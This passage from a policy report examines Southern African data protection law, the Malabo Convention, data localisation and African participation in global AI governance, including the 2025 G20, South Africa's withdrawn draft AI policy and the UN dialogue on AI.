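This makes the paper's main legal proposal, that states ratify the treaty and convert it into national law within 18 months, look unrealistic. Counted from publication, the deadline falls in mid-2027. Eleven SADC states would have to ratify by then, whereas 16 states across the whole continent ratified in the treaty's first ten years. Mozambique took 17 months to go from signature to ratification, and almost four years later it still had no data protection law. Angola ratified in February 2020, but its parliament approved a cybersecurity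 law only in August 2026 (allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026)).

Some also doubt whether the treaty is worth the effort. It was first drafted in 2011, before the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that has since influenced many SADC laws. Opponents organised an online petition against it in 2013, according to the timeline in Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024). Musoni and colleagues report that governments in the region use security laws to punish critics, so broad cybercrime powers are a legitimate concern.

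The vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also defended the treaty in October 2025, urging states to ratify it as a protection against unchecked surveillance (allAfrica's *Gambia*). Technology groups in Kenya accept that the treaty has weaknesses but want their country to join so that it can propose amendments (Citizen Digital's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*). They also want Kenya to declare its sovereignty over national security data, which could weaken the treaty's protection where surveillance is most likely.

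In contrast, Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues in allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) that Africa has enough legal texts and needs institutions that can work together under pressure. According to an INTERPOL assessment cited in the article, reported losses from cybercrime rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. But a 2025 INTERPOL operation involving 18 African countries and the United Kingdom led to 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. The United Kingdom cannot join an AU treaty, so effective police cooperation does not depend on the Malabo Convention.

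Ratifying the treaty would still give SADC states a common minimum standard and a say in revising it. But national laws and working regulators matter more for the identity check. Neither SAIIA paper examines the treaty's clauses or the objections to them.

### Keeping data at home or letting it flow

Data localisation rules require companies to keep certain data on servers inside the country. Supporters want the data to stay within reach of local courts and hope that demand for storage will help build a local industry. Under a free-flow policy, companies can process data wherever it is cheapest, which helps small firms that cannot afford servers in every market. But the data may end up beyond the reach of the law meant to protect it. Localisation does not protect people's data from their own government, and it can make the data easier for that government to access.

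The identity check falls between the two, because the registers would stay in their home countries but answers to queries would cross borders, and the companies that receive them would have to keep some record. FinMark therefore recommends, in draft, that states grant exemptions from localisation rules and set common limits on how long companies may keep the data. Mzinyati and Cloete's claim that the scheme preserves national sovereignty over citizens' data is only partly true.

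The AU's Data Policy Framework treats data as a strategic asset and favours common rules that would let data move within Africa. The framework is not binding and is broad enough for both SAIIA papers to rely on it. Musoni and colleagues draw on it for data justice, while Mzinyati and Cloete want SADC to use it to harmonise laws and promote data exchange.

The African Continental Free Trade Area, which aims to create a single African market, has firmer rules in its Digital Trade Protocol. The protocol requires states to allow data transfers for digital trade and restricts demands for local servers, with exceptions for public policy and security. Musoni and colleagues described it in August 2024 as still under negotiation, but the AU had adopted it that February. The African Union's index, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, gives no date for the protocol's entry into force.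 This is weak evidence that the protocol is not yet in force, because the index also gives no date for the Malabo Convention, which is in force.

Mishra and Kugler (2024), in *International Community in the Global Digital Economy*, argue that African states have enough interests in common to build shared rules on data flows, privacy and cyber security. They see governments' fear of losing sovereignty as a major obstacle. Musoni and colleagues are more worried about individuals, because in a single digital market people's data could go to any of the 18 African countries that had no data protection law in October 2023. The Malabo Convention would not solve this problem, since it restricts only transfers to countries outside the AU.

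One compromise would be to let data flow freely only between states that have a data protection law and a working regulator. On the 2023 figures, seven SADC members would qualify: Angola, Botswana, Eswatini, Mauritius, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. This rule would reward states for enforcing their laws, but at first it would exclude Lesotho, whose migrants took part in the first pilot.

### Stronger rights or fewer safeguards

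The two SAIIA papers appear to contradict each other. In 2024 Mzinyati and Cloete joined Musoni in calling for "tougher measures" to protect digital rights. A year later they listed "overemphasis on data safeguards" as a barrier to the region's progress and argued that it restricts growth. They believe African laws concentrate on privacy and neglect "enablers" such as data portability and localisation.

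The 2025 paper bases this claim on the number of African countries with data protection laws, which has tripled since 2012. That number does not show that anyone enforces the laws or that they have held back any business. Only seven SADC states have working regulators, so weak enforcement seems the more likely problem. The claim also conflicts with the rest of the paper, which treats the lack of legal safeguards as a grave risk to the identity scheme.

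The examples of enablers do not help either. Data portability, which lets people move their data between providers, is itself a right, and Musoni and colleagues list it among those SADC laws already grant. Localisation usually restricts the cross-border exchange that Mzinyati and Cloete want to encourage.

The papers are easier to reconcile if the complaint is that the laws omit useful provisions, rather than that they protect people too much. On this reading, stronger rights make data exchange easier. Both papers support harmonised laws, and the 2025 paper accepts that people will use digital services more if they trust them. An effective regulator also gives other states a reason to allow data across their borders.

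Some conflicts would remain. Musoni and colleagues want states to avoid any technology that could exclude part of the population. Taken literally, this would rule out the identity check, because digital identity systems can exclude people who cannot afford a smartphone, as FinMark's forum noted. But without the check, many migrants would have to keep relying on cash. It makes more sense to compare the scheme with current conditions and to require an offline alternative, which Mzinyati and Cloete recommend for digital services in general.

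FinMark's forum recommended biometric checks for new customers to guard against fraud. Biometrics are a harder case because they could protect migrants from impersonation but would also create more of the data that Musoni and colleagues fear governments will misuse, and nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. Neither paper offers a rule for making this trade-off. The human rights assessment proposed in 2024 would be a good place to decide the matter, if governments carry it out before the central banks settle the design.

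## African participation in making AI rules

Southern African governments have little say over AI rules, because foreign governments and companies write most of them. Mzinyati and Cloete partly blame travel costs and visa restrictions, which keep independent experts and civil society groups away from international meetings where African states struggle to influence the agenda. They also argue that the region's patchy laws, particularly its slow ratification of the Malabo Convention, undermine its credibility.

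The evidence on cost is thin. Mzinyati and Cloete rely on one 2025 text by IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, about civil society groups across the Global South. They give no figures for refused visas or travel budgets, and the text provides little evidence about government delegations. But others have made similar complaints. Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town, listed financial, technical and institutional barriers in its comments on a draft UN text. *India AI Impact Summit*, by CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Uganda, describes a gap in African representation at the 2026 summit.

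The argument about law is harder to accept. Mzinyati and Cloete call unified domestic rules the "necessary antecedent to authoritative global engagement". Yet the US had the companies and the market to shape the rules of the internet for decades without a comprehensive federal privacy law. SAIIA's 2026 op-ed on AI also weakens the claim by arguing that the BRICS states regulate differently because their capacities differ, and that they can bargain together without a common rulebook. If that is true of Brazil and China, it could also be true of Malawi and Mauritius. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a delegation knows what to ask for when its government has already agreed a policy.

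Mzinyati and Cloete's most practical proposal is a regional fund to pay the travel costs of independent experts and civil society groups. The fund would not solve visa problems, and governments might prefer not to pay for their critics, but it addresses a specific obstacle at a modest cost. They also want SADC states to agree on positions at the Southern Africa Internet Governance Forum before attending the African and global forums. SAIIA has done some of this groundwork itself. In March 2025, it joined the AU's development agency and the UN Development Programme in briefing African diplomats in Addis Ababa on the G20 (UNDP 2025).

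### The Compact, the strategy and the Kigali promises

The common position Mzinyati and Cloete have in mind is the African Digital Compact, which the AU's Executive Council adopted in 2024. It covers digital policy in general, including development, rights and inclusion. In the AU's text, African countries "must coordinate common positions on digital policy and AI governance issues", which implies that states still have to work out a shared position on AI.

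The African Compact urged African states to take an effective part in negotiating the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital cooperation. The UN adopted that agreement in September 2024, a month after the AU published the African Compact and more than a year before SAIIA recommended using it. The African Compact can still guide states in follow-up talks, but someone has to turn it into specific demands.

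Other African specialists value the document but doubt that it will be carried out. Research ICT Africa's *Governing data as a public good* describes it as a landmark that could align African efforts "if effectively implemented". At a webinar in September 2025, Moctar Yedaly of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise said it followed many earlier continental technology plans and pointed to a lack of resources and implementation, according to Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact*.

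The AU's Continental AI Strategy, published in July 2024, calls on member states to adopt their own AI policies. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, names Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few that have done so. Slides from the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries in Geneva, list the strategy's priorities as datasets, skills, research, support for start-ups, and ethical and technical standards. The strategy also calls for Africans to take part in international rule-making to counter "AI colonialism".

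The slides explain how a common position could work. Negotiators would cite the strategy's principles of fairness and the digital trade protocol's annexes on data and AI as existing regional standards, and ask the World Trade Organization and UN bodies to recognise them. This is more concrete than anything Mzinyati and Cloete propose for the Compact. CIPESA also recommends building negotiating positions on the strategy. SAIIA seems to have written little about the strategy. The op-ed mentions its preference for indigenous solutions in half a sentence, then discusses Africa's shortage of electricity.

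Mzinyati and Cloete also want SADC to build on the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali in April 2025, where governments adopted an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The paper says the summit established an Africa AI Council and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. That sum is 1,200 times the size of the health partnership between OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, and there is no public sign that anyone has raised it. It is also unclear what the council has achieved, so SADC leaders have little reason yet to treat either as the "concrete continental momentum" that the paper describes.

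### The 2025 G20

South Africa's G20 presidency was a good test of the remedy because an African government chaired the meetings and the AU had its own seat. SAIIA ran the T20 that year with the Institute for Global Dialogue and the University of Johannesburg's Institute for Pan African Thought and Conversation. The T20's final communiqué (T20 South Africa, 2025) has a chapter on digital transformation.

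SAIIA's researchers do not appear to have written that chapter. None of the 20 people listed for the digital task force worked at SAIIA. The list begins with Alison Gillwald, the founding director of Research ICT Africa, and includes three people from the Institute for Global Dialogue and others from institutions in Ghana, Ethiopia, India, Brazil, China and elsewhere. SAIIA was instead a convenor of the recommendations. Its chief executive signed the preamble with the other two heads, and a leftover link in the trade chapter leads to a file on SAIIA's document server, so the institute probably hosted or edited the text.

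The task force emphasised different problems from SAIIA. It found that governments respond to digital exclusion mainly by building infrastructure, although the evidence increasingly points to cost, low literacy and a lack of content in local languages. GSMA's figures support this, because most Africans who are offline already have mobile internet coverage. The task force also warned that badly designed digital public infrastructure can widen inequality, and that a few companies and countries control most investment in AI. It wanted governance to cover the whole AI supply chain, from mining to data labelling and content moderation.

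South Africa also set up an AI task force for G20 governments, which met in Cape Town in September 2025. It produced the G20 statement *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025). The table compares this statement with the T20's five recommendations.

| T20 digital task force | AI task force's statement |
|---|---|
| Pay for the digital statistics that policymakers lack | No equivalent |
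| Support fair, rights-promoting data governance | Data governance is "an imperative" for equitable AI, with an annex on priorities |
| Put people first in digital public infrastructure and new technologies | General support for human-centric AI and data in local languages |
| Protect platform workers | No equivalent |
| Harmonise rules on digital currencies | No equivalent |

Other G20 groups dealt with the digital economy, employment and finance, so the gaps do not mean that governments rejected the missing proposals. The T20 was also not necessarily responsible for the match on data governance. The AU, a UN office and Research ICT Africa produced the data governance paper behind the annex. Research ICT Africa's *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* (2025) explains that the organisation was officially advising the G20 while contributing to the T20 task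 force. It had a more direct route than SAIIA into the official text on data governance.

The statement's main offer to Africa was the AI for Africa Initiative, which the AU developed with the South African presidency. The initiative is meant to increase access to computing power, training, datasets and infrastructure, and to support "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", a phrase close to SAIIA's vocabulary. Its terms are weak, because it is a "voluntary platform" that depends on voluntary contributions and has no budget, deadline or named donor.

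The document's form was also weak. South Africa issued it as a chair's statement, which presidencies generally use when members cannot agree on a joint text. Such a statement carries the host's authority but does not commit other members. The leaders' declaration in Johannesburg that November did include the initiative, although the US boycotted the summit.

In its statement on the initiative, the South Centre (2025) warned that Africa's national strategies, AU frameworks and trade rules could conflict. This supports Mzinyati and Cloete's concern about fragmentation. Despite fragmented laws, the AU and South Africa agreed on what to ask for, but they failed to get a firm commitment to fund it.

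### After the presidency

The US took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and promised to return the group to its "core mission", according to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*. By July 2026 it had cut much of the agenda, according to sources quoted in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026). It then left South Africa off the guest list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The list also left out the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (3 December 2026).

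There is no public evidence that AI for Africa has received money or attention under the US presidency of the G20. The parts of the 2025 agenda most likely to survive are those run by other organisations. For example, UNESCO set up a facility to advise governments on technology policy during South Africa's G20 presidency, and it can continue without being invited to the G20 summit in Miami.

The op-ed lists several other places where African states can negotiate. BRICS wants the UN to lead on AI governance instead of bodies tied to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration at India's 2026 summit that makes wider access to computing power a goal. In July 2026 South Africa became one of 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai. The op-ed notes that none of this has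 added "a chip fabricator or a megawatt". It also describes the Shanghai body as a way for Beijing to present itself as a rule-maker, so African members may find that it serves China's aims more than their own.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

If weak domestic policy reduces a country's influence abroad, South Africa should have lost influence in 2026. The government published a draft national AI policy of about 86 pages on 10 April and invited comments until 10 June. It had chosen to have existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors, rather than create a single AI regulator, under five themes: skills, responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, cultural preservation and human-centred use (summarised in Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026)). The draft also proposed a national AI commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI.

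News24 then discovered that some of the academic sources did not exist. TechCentral reported that at least six of the 67 references were at issue. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). ITWeb reported that the formal notice followed on 12 June.

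SAIIA's op-ed is its main published comment on the affair, though a disclaimer attributes the views to the author alone. The op-ed states as fact that the department used generative AI to write the draft and did not check the results, while CADE's *South Africa appoints expert panel to rewrite withdrawn AI policy draft* describes the references only as potentially AI-generated. The op-ed presents much of the draft as sound and concludes that "leadership abroad depends on capability at home". It does not assess the commission or the insurance fund in any detail.

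Malatsi appointed seven experts to help fix the policy. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel, and Gillwald is a member. An official told MPs that the panel only advises the minister and that the department will redraft the policy (ITWeb), though some reports describe the panel as rewriting it.

The department first planned to send a new draft to cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By late October, the cabinet target had moved to March 2027, with public comment to follow, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The final policy was originally due that month. On 24 November, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that officials had told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it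 on the redraft. The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

President Cyril Ramaphosa has announced a separate AI Action Plan, after a week in Silicon Valley with start-up founders and at least 30 students. It will set "immediate priorities" for the country, according to SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026). It is unclear how this plan for using AI will fit with the redrafted policy for governing it, and the plan could be finished first.

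The affair was embarrassing but has had little visible effect on South Africa's influence. The country chaired the G20's AI task force in 2025 without a national AI policy, and it helped found the Shanghai organisation less than three months after withdrawing its draft. Its exclusion from the Miami meeting followed a wider dispute with the US. Access to meetings seems to depend more on diplomatic relations than on domestic law. The damage is more likely to appear during the meetings themselves, because South African negotiators have no agreed national position on questions such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

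### Ownership, safety and evidence

The fictitious references are also a small example of an AI safety problem, because people relied on a system's output without checking it. SAIIA writes about surveillance, bias and lost jobs, but writes little about how to test whether an AI system is safe. Other African researchers have begun to work on this. In 2025 Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with roots in South Africa, led a white paper setting out an African agenda for AI safety. The centre then joined the University of Cape Town in a project to set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with Canadian and British funding.

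The white paper raises the same concerns as SAIIA about foreign dependence and scarce computing power. It adds risks such as deepfakes in elections, and its proposals include an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual AU forum on the subject. These proposals suit countries that will be using foreign models for years. An institute can test a model in Shona or Amharic without owning the data centre where it was trained, although it still needs some computing power and the developer's cooperation. Ownership would not make a model safe, because a system running on a server in Johannesburg can still give dangerous medical advice in isiZulu.

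This weakens the op-ed's claim that only those who own the machines write the rules. African researchers are well placed to produce reliable evidence about how models fail in African languages, which would be useful to regulators everywhere. But this evidence would not give the researchers the power to make a company fix the faults. They would still need the kind of joint bargaining SAIIA recommends.

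Research ICT Africa puts more weight on evidence about people than on tests of models. The T20 task force, which lists Gillwald first, made digital statistics its first recommendation because most African countries lack the basic figures to measure their progress. Research ICT Africa also argues that digital public infrastructure in Africa will have to be very different from India's, since African economies are smaller and have less infrastructure. Mzinyati and Cloete accept that India's model needs adapting but still call it a "powerful reference model for Africa", and statistics would help to decide how much of it to copy.

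The three approaches are compatible, but they compete for the same money and often the same people. Gillwald, for example, was on both the T20 task force and the panel advising on South Africa's AI policy, and her organisation worked on the G20's data governance annex. Relying on such a small group gives those experts influence but leaves African governments with few alternatives when several negotiations take place at once.

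### The UN dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, unlike the G20 and BRICS. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, following a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, and scheduled the first session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The Dialogue cannot regulate or make binding decisions. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) compares it to the Internet Governance Forum, another UN meeting that influences the agenda without making rules.

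African organisations prepared for the session. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, run by the Global Center on AI Governance, consulted experts across the continent before sending in its proposals. Its *Submission to the UN call for written input* proposed a fund to pay for computing power and asked that future sessions be held in places that Africans can easily reach. The second request is easier to meet. Citizens of nearly all African countries need a visa to enter Switzerland, so holding the first session there reproduced one of the barriers that Mzinyati and Cloete describe.

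It is unclear how many African governments and organisations took part, or whether their proposals had any effect. Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* recommends that the AU take part in UN talks, which it sees as useful for sharing knowledge and regulating autonomous weapons. It also argues, using Kenya and Ethiopia as examples, that global rules cannot make up for weak domestic institutions because people experience the harms of AI locally. This is a better argument for domestic reform than the argument about credibility abroad, because a Kenyan wrongly refused a loan by an automated system needs a regulator in Kenya regardless of what the country's diplomats achieve.
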